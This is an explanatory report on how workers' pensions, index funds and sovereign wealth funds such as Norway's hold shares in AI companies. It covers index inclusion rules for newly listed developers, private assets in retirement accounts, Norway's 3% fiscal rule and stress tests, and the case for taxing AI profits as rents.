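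Migrant workers in the Gulf usually receive a lump sum from their employer when they leave. The standard payment in the United Arab Emirates is 21 days' basic pay for each of the first five years, so five years at a basic wage of $400 a month would earn about $1,400. A migrant who loses a job to AI normally also loses the right to stay, and returns to a country such as India or Nepal with that payment and any savings. The host country's sovereign wealth fund may meanwhile have made money from AI.

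### Comparing an Australian, a German and an Indian worker

This calculation estimates how much AI stock a worker in each country has through a pension. It divides the assets of the country's pension plans at the end of 2024 by its working-age population, which is about 17.5 million in Australia, 53 million in Germany and 985 million in India. It also relies on the following assumptions.

- Australian plans have 48.9% of their assets in shares and German plans 8.3%.
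- Half of the shares in Australian and German plans are foreign, and Indian plans own no foreign shares.
- Companies that build AI or supply its hardware make up 20% of the foreign shares and none of the domestic ones.

| Per working-age person | Australia | Germany | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension assets | $136,700 | $5,400 | $530 |
| Held in shares | $66,800 | $450 | not estimated |
| Held in foreign shares | $33,400 | $220 | $0 |
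| Held in AI companies | $6,700 | $45 | $0 |

The average Australian has about 150 times the AI exposure of the average German. Most of the gap comes from the amount saved, which is 25 times as large in Australia. The remaining factor of six comes from Australians' greater preference for shares. If German plans copied the Australian mix of assets, the average German's exposure would rise only to about $260.

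The 20% is a guess, but changing it would not alter the ratio between the Australian and German figures. The assumptions about German pensions affect it more. But even if German pensions had three times the assets assumed and held only foreign shares, the German figure would be about $270, a twenty-fifth of the Australian one. If Indian plans invested as the calculation assumes German ones do, the average Indian would have about $4 in AI companies.

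Averages also overstate what the typical worker owns. Older and better-paid Australians have much larger accounts than others, and some of the money belongs to people who have already retired. If the median Australian worker has half the average, that worker's stake is about $3,300. The typical German has some kind of plan, but it may be an employer's promise or an insurance contract. Nearly three quarters of working-age Indians are in no pension scheme, so the typical working-age Indian has no stake through a pension.

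The comparison leaves out public reserves and shares that people buy for themselves. Including them would add something in all three countries, though mostly for the better-off. If the price of AI shares doubled, the average Australian would gain $6,700, about seven weeks' pay for someone earning $50,000 a year. A German on the same salary would gain less than two hours' pay.

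## Which AI companies do pension and index funds hold?

The comparison of Australian, German and Indian workers assumed that AI companies make up 20% of a fund's foreign shares. That is about right for a world index fund if one counts the largest chip makers and cloud companies as AI companies. For a fund that tracks the S&P 500, the share can be anywhere from 0% to 62%, depending on how one defines an AI company.

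### Chip makers, cloud companies, developers and users

NVIDIA and AMD design processors that train and run AI models, Broadcom helps other companies design their own, and Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix make memory. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of the advanced processors. All of these chip companies are publicly traded.

Cloud companies fill data centres with these chips and rent out the computing power. The largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company. Meta, which owns Facebook, builds data centres on a similar scale for its own use. All four companies are also listed on stock exchanges.

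Developers train the models. Alphabet and Meta do this and also run data centres. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026. xAI, which makes Grok, belongs to the rocket and satellite company SpaceX, which listed in June. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private, so savers can't buy its shares on a stock exchange.

Banks, retailers, insurers and much of the rest of the economy use AI. Index funds hold shares in the large listed companies among them, but many users are partnerships, family businesses or public bodies. If a law partnership replaces its junior staff with software, the savings go to the partners or their clients, not to pension funds.

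Some "world" funds leave out important AI suppliers. The MSCI World index covers 23 developed countries but not Taiwan or South Korea, so funds that track it hold no shares in TSMC, Samsung or SK Hynix.

### How much of a $100,000 balance depends on AI?

The table shows how much of a $100,000 balance is invested in each company. The first column uses the holdings of a large S&P 500 fund as listed by Stock Alarm, a market data site. The last column uses the weights MSCI (2026) published for its World index on 30 October 2026. The middle column rescales those weights to include only the index's American companies, which make up 72.77% of the index. These are mostly the same companies as in the S&P 500.

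| Company | S&P 500 fund, before the autumn fall | American part of MSCI World, 30 October | MSCI World, 30 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | $8,570 | $7,210 | $5,250 |
| Apple | $7,210 | $7,760 | $5,650 |
| Microsoft | $5,820 | $5,650 | $4,110 |
| Alphabet | $5,450 | $4,510 | $3,280 |
| Amazon | $3,730 | $3,570 | $2,600 |
| Broadcom | $2,650 | $2,250 | $1,640 |
| Meta | $2,410 | $2,080 | $1,510 |
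| Tesla | $1,590 | $1,760 | $1,280 |

Stock Alarm's list is undated, but its figures imply an NVIDIA share price of about $238, so it appears to predate NVIDIA's 47% fall in October and November. If the rest of the index had not moved, that fall would have cut NVIDIA's weight from 8.6% to about 4.7%.

Without Apple and Tesla, the six remaining companies account for $28,600 of the balance in the S&P 500 fund, $25,300 in the American fund and $18,400 in the world fund. Micron and AMD add another $3,300 in the S&P 500 fund.

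Whether to leave out Apple is a matter of judgement, and other choices about which companies to count change the result far more. Compare the Cloud's *S&P 500 analysis* reports how BestBrokers, a site that compares stockbrokers, sorted the whole index by each company's role in the AI economy, using market values from July 2026. BestBrokers found that 218 companies had a material connection to AI. The next table adds its categories one at a time.

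| What counts as AI | Share of the S&P 500 | Part of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies whose main business is AI models | 0% | $0 |
| Chip and hardware suppliers | 18.1% | $18,140 |
| The above, plus five cloud and model companies | 35.3% | $35,320 |
| The above, plus AI software and applications | 46.1% | $46,140 |
| All eight of BestBrokers' categories | 62.0% | $62,040 |

BestBrokers counts the whole value of each company, including businesses that have little to do with AI. Amazon also delivers groceries, and Meta earns its money from advertising. If AI accounted for only a third of the value of the five cloud and model companies, the 35% in the third row would drop to 24%.

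Official industry labels also don't reliably identify AI companies. MSCI's *Large IPOs and Index Inclusion* (2026) classifies SpaceX as a telecommunications company because its satellite internet service brings in most of its revenue. A count based on industry codes would therefore leave out xAI, which is part of SpaceX.

The narrow definitions are useful for estimating how much a saver would gain if AI developers became extremely profitable. A wider definition is more useful for studying lost wages, because a bank that replaces clerks with software may keep part of what it paid them as profit. The 62% figure from the wide definition is not the share of a saver's returns that will come from AI.

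### Owning OpenAI and Anthropic through other investors

Savers had a small stake in both developers before either listed, because listed companies had invested in them. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of it. OpenAI has since sold new shares, which would reduce Microsoft's stake to about 23% if Microsoft bought none of them. In June 2026 CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gave OpenAI's value as $852 billion. At that value, a 23% stake would be worth $196 billion, or about 5% of Microsoft's market value. The $5,820 that the S&P 500 saver has in Microsoft would then include a stake of roughly $310 in OpenAI.

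Alphabet and Amazon are large investors in Anthropic. Alphabet owned about 14% in early 2025, according to court documents, though Anthropic's later share sales have probably diluted that stake. A 10% stake would have been worth $150 billion at Anthropic's listing price and would account for about $240 of the saver's $5,450 in Alphabet. SoftBank, a listed Japanese investment company, owns more than a tenth of OpenAI, so world index funds also have some exposure to OpenAI through their Japanese shares.

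Some actively managed mutual funds also invested early. Fidelity co-led Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025, and T. Rowe Price took part. American rules let a mutual fund put up to 15% of its assets into investments that it can't sell quickly, so workers with one of these funds in their 401(k) could own a small stake in Anthropic before the public could buy shares.

Pension and sovereign funds invested directly in private rounds, though most have not disclosed how much.

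| Investor | Developer | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| An arm of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund | Anthropic | About $500 million in 2024, for shares from the bankrupt exchange FTX |
| Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan | Anthropic | Undisclosed part of the $13 billion round of September 2025 |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | Undisclosed parts of the same round and the next one |
| GIC, Singapore | Anthropic | Co-led the $30 billion round of February 2026, reportedly with $1.5 billion |
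| Temasek, Singapore | Anthropic | Undisclosed part of the same $30 billion round |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investor | OpenAI | Undisclosed part of the $6.6 billion round of October 2024 |
| Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund | xAI | $3 billion in early 2026, later exchanged for SpaceX shares |

The February 2026 round valued Anthropic at $380 billion. If GIC did invest $1.5 billion, and later share sales diluted its stake by a tenth, the stake was worth about $5.3 billion at the listing price. The $3.8 billion gain is roughly $1,000 per Singaporean citizen, although Singapore's spending rule would release it over many years. Members of the Ontario plan have defined-benefit pensions, so a similar gain would mainly strengthen the plan's finances.

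### Which developers have listed their shares?

Two of the three best-known private companies with AI models went public in 2026. SpaceX went first, in June, at a valuation well above $1 trillion. It soon joined the Nasdaq-100, an index of 100 of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange.

On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, at $83 a share. It offered 980 million shares, worth $81.3 billion, and trading began the next day. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). That figure counts shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. On that basis, the offering was 5.4% of the company.

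OpenAI sent US regulators a confidential draft of its listing documents in June. It said it had not made a final decision on timing (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026). It still had not listed in early December.

### How does a new company enter an index?

After a company lists its shares, each index publisher decides whether and when to add it to an index. The publisher first checks whether the company is eligible, usually by its size, country, exchange and free float. It may then impose a waiting period so that buyers and sellers can settle on a price. Finally, it calculates the company's weight in the index, and the funds that track the index buy enough shares to match it.

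Several publishers shortened the wait for very large companies in 2026.

| Index | Earliest entry for a very large new company | Float required | Basis of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 12 months | 10% of shares | Float |
| S&P Total Market Index | About a week | 10% of shares, or a large enough float in dollars | Float |
| Nasdaq-100 | After 15 trading days | No minimum | Listed value, up to three times the float |
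| Russell US indexes | After 5 trading days | 5%, with an exception for shares due for release within a year | Float |
| MSCI World | After 10 trading days | About $13 billion for a US company | Float |

S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) considered relaxing the S&P 500's rules for the largest companies but decided in June not to change them. Anthropic therefore can't enter the index before November 2027, and its float has to grow first. A company must also have made a profit in its latest quarter and over its latest four quarters combined. S&P did relax the float rule for its total-market indexes, which aim to cover nearly every American share. So two savers who both think they own "the American market" can get Anthropic shares a year or more apart, depending on which index their fund tracks.

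MSCI has had its fast track since 2007. FTSE Russell introduced one for the Russell indexes in May 2026, after investors broadly supported it in the *Market Consultation* (2026). They were divided on whether to relax the float requirement as well, and FTSE Russell kept it, apart from the exception in the table.

The Nasdaq-100's new rules took effect on 1 May. Nasdaq (2026) ranks a newly listed company by its total value at the close of its seventh trading day. If the company is among the 40 largest, Nasdaq normally announces the change on the tenth trading day and adds the company after the fifteenth. Other companies still have to wait at least three months.

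Anthropic's first weeks of trading followed this timetable closely. Its seventh trading day was 30 November, and Nasdaq announced its addition to the Nasdaq-100 on the tenth trading day, 3 December. The fifteenth is 10 December, but Anthropic will join on 21 December instead because the index's annual review is so close. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) notes that SpaceX benefited from the same rules.

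Funds with more than $800 billion in assets track the Nasdaq-100. They may buy roughly $6 billion of Anthropic shares, according to market estimates in Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). JPMorgan expects demand of more than $12 billion, Parekh reports in *AI* (2026). A rough calculation from Nasdaq's formula gives $11 billion at the offer price, but it uses the whole index's March value. If the other companies in the index have risen since then, Anthropic's weight and the funds' purchases will be smaller.

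### A $1 trillion company that floats a tenth of its shares

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion lists and sells a tenth of its shares, so its float is worth $100 billion. Its founders, staff and early investors have agreed not to sell for some months, a common arrangement called a lock-up.

The company makes up about 0.11% of the MSCI World index, which was worth $89.6 trillion at the end of October. A saver with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the index owns $111 of the company. The American part of the index was worth about $65 trillion, so the same saver would own about $153 of the company in a fund that holds only American stocks from the index. A saver in an S&P 500 fund owns none of the company for at least a year.

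The Nasdaq-100 would give the same company a larger weight. The index would count the company at three times its float, or $300 billion, because that is less than its listed value of $1 trillion. In Nasdaq's example, $180 billion was equal to a weight of about 1% in March 2026, so the new company would get around 1.7%, or $1,700 of the saver's $100,000. Funds with $800 billion would need to buy about $13 billion of its shares, 13% of all those available.

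If prices have not changed when the lock-ups end and the float reaches 80%, the saver's stake rises to about $890 in the world fund and $1,210 in the American one. The funds have to buy the additional shares at the market price at that time.

These amounts are small, so the waiting period matters little to most savers. If the company's shares double in their first year, a saver whose American fund bought at the start gains $153. If the shares halve, the saver loses about half that amount. MSCI's *What the SpaceX IPO Means for Investors* (2026) reached a similar result by simulating a SpaceX listing in early 2023. SpaceX performed extremely well in the simulation, but its weight in the MSCI USA index had reached only 0.58% by April 2026, even with a float of 25%.

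Supporters of early entry point to past newcomers that became giants. MSCI's *When Giants Go Public* reports that nearly 60% of the MSCI USA index's value comes from companies that were not public 50 years ago, and that investors had to own new entrants early to capture the biggest winners.

Opponents worry that funds may overpay. Some respondents to Nasdaq's February 2026 consultation warned that a shorter wait would give the market less time to find a fair price and could send index money into unproven or overvalued shares (Nasdaq, 2026). *Letter Type B*, a form letter sent to the US securities regulator (the SEC), made the same objection and also opposed Nasdaq's original plan to weight companies at up to five times their float, a multiple Nasdaq later reduced to three. The risk of overpaying seems most serious for funds that track the Nasdaq-100, which must buy an unusually large part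 of a small float on a date that traders know in advance.

### Have insiders already taken most of the gain?

People often complain that AI developers stay private until most of their growth is over and then sell expensive shares to ordinary savers. Anthropic's valuations provide a way to test this.

| Date | Valuation | Listing valuation as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | $4.1 billion | 366 |
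| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | 24 |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | 8.2 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | 3.9 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | 1.6 |
| November 2026 (listing) | $1.5 trillion | 1 |

The multiples overstate what investors earned, because part of each increase is new money that the company raised. In the IPO, for example, Anthropic received $79.4 billion. Without that money it was worth about $1.42 trillion, so someone who invested in May had gained about 47% by November, rather than 55%. Dilution matters more for earlier investors, but it can't explain most of the rise from $4.1 billion to $1.5 trillion.

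Index funds are very unlikely to earn as high a return on Anthropic as investors who bought Google at its listing. Google listed in 2004 at a valuation of about $23 billion, and the freely traded shares of its parent were worth $2.9 trillion in October 2026, about 128 times as much. If Anthropic rose by the same multiple from its listing price, it would be worth $192 trillion, more than twice the value of the whole MSCI World index.

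The other developers also became very large while they were private. MSCI's *How Megacap IPOs in 2026 Could Reshape Global Benchmarks* (2026) estimated that SpaceX was worth $837.5 billion in January 2026 and OpenAI $601.9 billion. OpenAI is now valued at $852 billion, more than five times its value of $157 billion in October 2024. Index funds have shared in that increase only through their holdings in Microsoft, SoftBank and a few other companies.

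A saver with $100,000 in a fund tracking the American stock market might have missed a gain of roughly $2,100 by November 2026 because Anthropic did not list in March 2025. This estimate assumes a listing at $61.5 billion with all shares freely tradable. The American market was worth about $50 trillion, so the saver would have held about $123 of Anthropic. Allowing for later dilution, those shares might have been worth 18 times as much by November 2026. For someone with $10,000 in the fund, the gain would have been about $210. If Anthropic had floated only a tenth of its shares, both gains would have been about a tenth as large, at least until the float grew.

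The complaint is largely right about who made the money, but an earlier listing would not have made ordinary savers rich. The complaint also leaves out the risk that private investors took. They put money into many AI companies that failed or stagnated, and comparing a successful company's listing price with its early valuations leaves out those losses.

The listing also doesn't look like a rush by insiders to sell to the public. Existing shareholders sold 23.6 million of the 980 million shares sold in the listing, for about $2 billion, and the rest of the money went to Anthropic. Lock-ups may partly explain why insiders sold so few, and they can sell more later. But they still own nearly 95% of the company, so if it keeps growing, most of the future gain will also go to them.

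### Private assets in retirement accounts

One response is to let workers invest before companies go public, through private funds in their 401(k)s. American law allows this, but the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 requires whoever chooses a plan's investments, usually the employer or a committee, to act prudently and in the members' interest. Workers can sue over bad choices or excessive fees, and fear of lawsuits has kept most private assets out of 401(k)s.

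The Labor Department, which enforces the law, said in 2020 that a professionally managed, diversified fund in a 401(k) could include some private equity. In 2021 it warned that people who run small plans were generally unlikely to be able to assess such investments. It withdrew that warning in August 2025, days after President Donald Trump ordered it to make private assets easier to offer. In 2026 the department proposed a rule that would give more legal protection to employers who properly considered factors such as fees, valuation and how easily the fund could sell its assets.

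Outside workplace plans, some IRAs allow savers to hold shares in private companies. But these companies generally sell shares only to people with an income above $200,000 or wealth above $1 million, excluding their home, so the workers most exposed to a loss of wages rarely qualify.

Supporters argue that a 30-year-old can wait decades for a return, so an asset that is hard to sell may suit a pension. Large defined-benefit plans such as Ontario Teachers' already own private companies, and a worker with a 401(k) arguably deserves the same choice. If companies now reach valuations of $1 trillion before they list, a portfolio of listed shares also covers less of the economy than it used to.

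But private funds often charge 2% a year or more, plus a percentage of the profits, while a large index fund may charge less than 0.1%. Nobody trades private shares daily, so their prices are partly estimates, and a worker who changes jobs may buy or sell at the wrong price. A 401(k) fund may also get worse investments than GIC or Fidelity, because popular developers can choose their investors, while developers whose shares are in less demand have more reason to seek money from small savers.

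The small size of the stake also weakens the case. Suppose that a worker has $100,000 in a retirement fund that puts 10% into private assets, and that 5% of those assets are Anthropic shares bought in May 2026. The worker has $500 in Anthropic and gains $235 by the time of the listing. An extra fee of 2% on the $10,000 of private assets costs $200 a year, however those assets perform.

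## How does Norway turn its shareholdings into public income?

Norway's sovereign wealth fund held about $11,000 of NVIDIA stock per resident in June 2026. South Korea's pension reserve held about one NVIDIA share per resident, worth $174, in March that year. The Norwegian state spends a small percentage of its fund's value each year through its ordinary budget. Norwegians can't withdraw any of the money themselves, and the fund doesn't pay them a cash dividend, as Alaska's does, or a pension, although its formal name is the Government Pension Fund Global.

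### From oil revenue to the state budget

Norway's government claimed sovereignty over its continental shelf in the 1960s. Oil was discovered in the North Sea in 1969, and the state made its first deposit in the fund in 1996, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Press conference 12 August* (2026). The money now moves in five steps.

1. The state collects income from oil and gas, partly by taxing oil companies and partly through its own stakes in fields and companies.
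2. It sets this income aside for the fund.
3. Norges Bank, the central bank, invests the money through a unit called Norges Bank Investment Management. It invests only abroad, because spending so much money inside Norway would overheat the economy.
4. The Storting, Norway's parliament, passes a budget that spends more than the state collects from the rest of the economy.
5. The fund covers the difference. The money joins tax revenue, and the state spends it on hospitals, schools, pensions and everything else.

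In practice, the state deposits only the petroleum income left after the transfer to the budget. The Norwegian Government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*, part of the original budget proposal for that year, put net petroleum income at 521 billion kroner and the transfer at 452 billion, leaving 69 billion for the fund. The state last made a net withdrawal in 2021.

The government also expected the fund to earn 461 billion kroner in interest, dividends and similar income. That is slightly more than the transfer, so Norway could have paid for it that year without using oil income or selling shares.

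| Money for spending outside the oil sector, 2026 | Billion kroner | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes from the rest of the economy | 1,560 | 72% |
| Other income | 152 | 7% |
| Transfer from the fund | 452 | 21% |

The government's own measure of fund spending, which adjusts for temporary swings in the state's finances, is higher, at 579 billion kroner or 26.8% of budget spending. The largest adjustment in 2026, of 94 billion kroner, mainly reflected a one-off change in when taxes were paid. Fortune (2026) likewise reports that the fund contributes about a fourth of budget spending.

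### The 3% rule

A guideline known as the fiscal rule links this spending to the fund's expected real return (its return after inflation). The government estimated that return at 4% when it introduced the rule in 2001. In 2017 it lowered the estimate to 3%, starting with the 2018 budget.

The rule applies over time, not to each year. The Ministry of Finance wants to be able to spend more in a recession and to cut spending only gradually after a market crash, so it aims to stay below 3% in normal years. It estimates that spending 2.7% in those years averages out to about 3% in the long run.

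If the fund's AI shares rise by 100 billion kroner, the rule eventually allows the state to spend about 3 billion kroner more each year, or roughly 540 kroner ($60) per resident. The other 97 billion stays invested. If the shares later lose the whole gain, the state has to end the extra spending, though it can do so over several years.

The fund has earned more than the rule assumes. Its real return after costs averaged 4.3% a year from 1998 to 2025, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures*. The state spent less than that, so part of the return stayed in the fund and increased the value of a 3% withdrawal.

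For 2027, the government proposed to spend 608.4 billion kroner, or 2.7% of the fund, as Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026) reports. A budget agreement between parties in November added 7.4 billion, bringing the total to 615.8 billion, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026). The agreement also capped the monthly price of kindergarten at 1,000 kroner, set the price of a monthly public transport pass at 499 kroner, and extended help with dental bills to everyone over 75. The fund's money is not earmarked once it enters the budget, so it cannot be traced to any of these items.

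A tax comparison shows more clearly what the fund is worth to workers. The same agreement reduced a planned cut in the national insurance contribution by 0.1 percentage points, which brings in nearly 2.5 billion kroner. On that basis, replacing the fund's 615.8 billion kroner would require raising the contribution by about 25 percentage points, even if nobody worked less as a result.

### The fund and its AI shares per resident

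The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is around $435,000 for each of Norway's roughly 5.6 million residents, and the spending planned for 2027 comes to about $12,200 per resident. Both dollar figures use a rate of about 9 kroner to the dollar, based on the conversion of 278 billion kroner to $31 billion in Asharq Al-Awsat's October article *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter* (2026).

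| | Whole fund, billion kroner | Per resident, kroner |
|---|---|---|
| Value on 30 September 2026 | 22,014 | 3,930,000 |
| Planned spending in 2027 | 615.8 | 110,000 |
| NVIDIA shares on 30 June 2026 | 612 | 109,000 |
| Alphabet shares on 30 June 2026 | 499 | 89,000 |
| Microsoft shares on 30 June 2026 | 347 | 62,000 |

The fund owns an average of 1.5% of the world's listed companies. In mid-2026 it owned 1.28% of NVIDIA, 1.17% of Alphabet, 1.27% of Microsoft and 1.7% of TSMC, according to Business Today's *Norway Wealth Fund Posts Record US$184 Billion Profit In First Half* (2026). The American stakes are below average partly because the Ministry of Finance gives North America a slightly lower weight than it has in a world index. The fund may not hold more than 10% of a company's voting shares, except in listed property companies, so it can influence AI companies but not control them.

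Besides the three in the table, the fund's largest holdings include Amazon, Broadcom, Samsung, ASML (which makes machines for chip factories), SK Hynix, Meta, Micron and AMD. Together these eleven companies made up 3,029 billion kroner, or 18.5%, of the fund's shares. Adding TSMC would bring that to around 20%, the share assumed earlier for Australian and German pension plans. But the fund owns so much more stock per person that its NVIDIA stake alone is worth more per Norwegian than the average Australian's $6,700 in AI companies.

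Norway's share of NVIDIA's after-tax profit for the quarter to July was about $836 million, little of which it received as cash. That share came to about $149 per resident, compared with $2.70 per resident in South Korea.

Nicolai Tangen, who runs the fund, told parliament that it had earned 1,614 billion kroner in five years from the seven largest American technology companies (Tangen, 2026, *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*). AI explains only part of this gain. At a spending rate of 3%, even the whole amount supports only 48 billion kroner of public spending a year, or about $960 per resident.

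The September valuation also predates much of NVIDIA's autumn crash. If the fund still owned 1.28% of the company, it lost nearly $15 billion, or $2,650 per resident, in the seven trading days when NVIDIA's market value fell by $1.16 trillion. The state does not have to cut this year's spending by anywhere near that amount, because the fiscal rule spreads losses over time as it does gains.

### What would an AI crash do to the fund?

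Each year, Norges Bank Investment Management estimates how much the fund could lose in several unlikely but severe scenarios. Its *Stress testing* describes the 2025 scenarios, including an "AI correction" in which heavy spending on AI fails to raise productivity.

In this scenario, share prices fall because investors expect lower profits and demand a higher return for holding shares. The fall spreads beyond AI companies as people who have lost money spend less and borrowing becomes harder. Central banks respond by cutting interest rates, which raises the value of the fund's bonds.

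| Investment | Value at end of 2025, billion kroner | Change | Gain or loss, billion kroner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 14,844 | −53% | −7,888 |
| Bonds | 5,655 | +10% | +582 |
| Property and infrastructure | 853 | −16% | −133 |
| Whole fund | 21,286 | −35% | −7,439 |

The fund's managers also calculated how past crises would affect today's portfolio. A repeat of the 2008 financial crisis would reduce its value by 29.8%, somewhat less than the AI scenario. Of the four scenarios they designed in 2025, only a breakup of the world economy into rival blocs was more damaging than the AI scenario, with a loss of 37%.

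In the 2024 version of the AI scenario, the fund fell by only 18%. The loss was larger in the next version partly because AI companies had grown as a share of the market and were investing more, but also because the managers assumed a crash that spread more widely. The increase therefore does not mean that an AI crash became twice as dangerous in a year. Javier Capape, a specialist in sovereign wealth funds, still cited the 18% figure in DW's *Norway wealth fund sounds alarm on AI stock market bubble* (2026).

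If the fund fell by 35% from its September value, it would be worth about 14,300 billion kroner. Spending 615.8 billion kroner a year would then take 4.3% of the fund annually. To return to 3%, the state would have to cut spending or raise taxes by a total of about 187 billion kroner a year, or $3,700 per resident, unless the fund recovered first. The loss in kroner might be smaller, because the krone has weakened in several past crises, which raises the kroner value of the fund's foreign assets.

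But an AI correction is a poor test of whether the fund could make up for lost wages, because if AI fails to raise productivity, it probably replaces fewer workers than people now expect. None of the four scenarios covers a worse case for Norwegians, in which AI replaces many workers while competition keeps AI companies' profits low, so that wages and the fund both suffer.

### Should the fund limit its largest holdings?

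At the end of 2025, shares in ten companies made up 21.3% of the fund's equity holdings, and seven of those companies were American technology firms. Tangen told parliament that the fund had never faced such a concentration of risk. The Ministry of Finance asked Norges Bank to assess the problem, and in August 2026 Norges Bank advised against limits on individual companies, sectors or countries.

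It mainly argued that a cap can exclude a fund from the companies with the best prospects. Market weights combine the judgements of all investors, and a fund with a cap replaces part of that judgement with its own. In Norges Bank's tests on data going back to 1994, lower caps on individual companies consistently produced lower returns.

That test covers only one stretch of history, in which a few very large companies did extremely well. Norges Bank also looked further back and found that concentration in the American market peaked in the late 1960s and again around 2000, with about a decade of weak returns each time. But there have been few such episodes. Ten-year returns were also only modestly different after periods of high concentration than after periods of low concentration, so this history gives limited support to either side.

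The practical objections seem stronger. Someone has to decide how much concentration is too much, and frequent trading to stay under a cap costs money. A limit on the technology sector would miss AI companies in other sectors, and index publishers sometimes reclassify companies. A limit on one company would stop working if the company split in two, even though the fund still owned the same businesses.

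A rough calculation shows that a company cap would give the fund little protection against a general AI crash. NVIDIA made up about 3.7% of the fund's shares in June. A 2% cap would have forced the fund to sell around 285 billion kroner of NVIDIA stock. If NVIDIA's price then halved and the shares bought with the proceeds held steady, the cap would have saved 142 billion kroner, or 0.6% of the fund. If all shares halved in price, it would have saved almost nothing.

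The fund already has a different protection, a rebalancing rule that keeps about 70% of it in shares. Managers therefore sell shares after large rises and buy after large falls. This limits how much of the fund AI shares can make up after a boom, but it doesn't reduce the weight of AI companies among the shares.

Outside experts disagree about how exposed this leaves Norway. Capape told DW that the fund was "unusually exposed", although it uses some financial contracts that can offset losses. The economist Karin Thorburn defended the strict mandate, which leaves managers almost no room to bet against the market, arguing that such bets are as likely to be wrong as right. Norges Bank suggested that the ministry consider investing more in unlisted assets over time. That might spread the risk, but the fund would have to buy a lot of property, infrastructure or private companies to make much difference.

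A cap would also be a disadvantage for a country that wants its fund to offset wages lost to AI, because it would reduce the fund's gains if AI companies became extremely profitable, which is when workers may need those gains most.

### What made the Norwegian model possible?

Norway acquired its starting capital cheaply because it claimed the continental shelf before private owners had built fortunes from the oil. It then used taxes and state ownership to collect most of the profit. The top tax rate on profits from its oil and gas fields is 78%. By June 2026, the state had put 5,598 billion kroner into the fund, after subtracting withdrawals. Investment returns had added 15,210 billion, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments*. Changes in the value of the krone accounted for most of the rest of the fund's value.

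A country without oil can copy Norway's investing but not the oil revenue that funded it. Norway had no special claim on AI companies and bought its shares at market prices with money it already had. Founders, employees and investors already own the leading AI companies, so no state can now claim them before they become private wealth. A government could still tax future profits more heavily or require companies to hand over new shares, but either measure would take from existing owners.

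How much a fund can pay out per resident depends as much on population as on the fund's size. If the United States owned the whole Norwegian fund, the fund would hold about $7,200 per resident. A 3% payout would be roughly $215 per resident a year, less than a fiftieth of what Norway plans to spend per resident in 2027.

High taxes allowed Norway to leave the money invested. Taxes and other non-oil income cover about four fifths of spending outside the oil sector. If the fund had to cover all of that spending, about 2,165 billion kroner in 2026, the state would need to withdraw nearly 10% of the fund's value a year, and the fund would soon shrink.

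AI could weaken this condition even in Norway, since much of that tax revenue comes from wages and from what people buy with them. If taxes from the rest of the economy fell by a tenth, the state would lose 156 billion kroner a year. To replace that income at a payout rate of 3%, the fund would need another 5,200 billion kroner, equal to almost a quarter of what it held in September.

Parliament could vote to spend more, so keeping the payout near 3% depends on broad political agreement. In the November 2026 negotiations, the parties changed fund spending by about 1% of the amount the government had proposed, and spending came to about 2.7% of the fund. Restraint is easier to agree on while the fund is growing. Fund spending rose from 410 billion kroner in 2024 to a planned 579 billion in 2026 without exceeding the rule, but a long fall in share prices would make the rule harder to follow.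 Norges Bank publishes its stress tests partly so that the public knows large losses can happen and does not abandon the strategy when they do.

Of these conditions, this agreement may be the easiest to reproduce for AI in countries where people trust their institutions. Elsewhere, voters who are losing their jobs may reasonably ask why their government is saving for later generations instead of helping them now.

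### Are AI profits like oil rents?

Economists use "rent" for income beyond what it takes to get someone to supply a good. If a barrel of oil costs $30 to produce, including a normal return for investors, and sells for $80, the other $50 is rent. Companies will still pump the oil if the state takes most of the rent, which is why Norway can tax oil profits at 78%.

The case for treating AI profits the same way starts with market power. A few companies control advanced chips, large data centres and the models that run on them, and newcomers need enormous sums to compete. Norges Bank notes that globalisation and technological change have made it easier for dominant companies to gain market share. If customers pay high prices because they have few alternatives, part of the profit is rent.

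Another argument is that the public has a claim on AI profits similar to Norwegians' claim on the oil under the sea, because the public supplied the raw material. Developers train models on text, images and code that millions of people created, and the underlying research drew on decades of public funding.

A tax on rent could raise a lot of money. NVIDIA's income tax for the quarter to July 2026 was $11.8 billion. At Norway's 78% tax rate on oil profits, the bill would have been about five times as much. If all the profit taken by the higher rate were rent, NVIDIA would still have made the same chips.

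The opposing view is that much of this profit is a reward for investment and risk. Unlike oil, chips and AI models exist only because companies paid to develop them. DW reports that large technology companies are expected to invest more than $1 trillion in AI infrastructure, and the Norwegian stress test shows how much shareholders could lose if that spending fails to pay off. A government that took most of the profit from successful companies and left investors with all the losses would discourage further investment. Norway avoids much of this problem with oil by letting companies deduct their investment immediately and refunding part of the tax value of their losses, and an AI tax would need similar provisions.

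AI companies can also move more easily than an oil field. Data centres stay where they are once built, but a company can put the next one in another country or shift its patents and profits there. Competition may also remove the rent altogether. Chinese developers already offer capable models at a fraction of American costs, according to DW. If prices fall far enough, customers will get most of the benefit and little profit will be left to tax.

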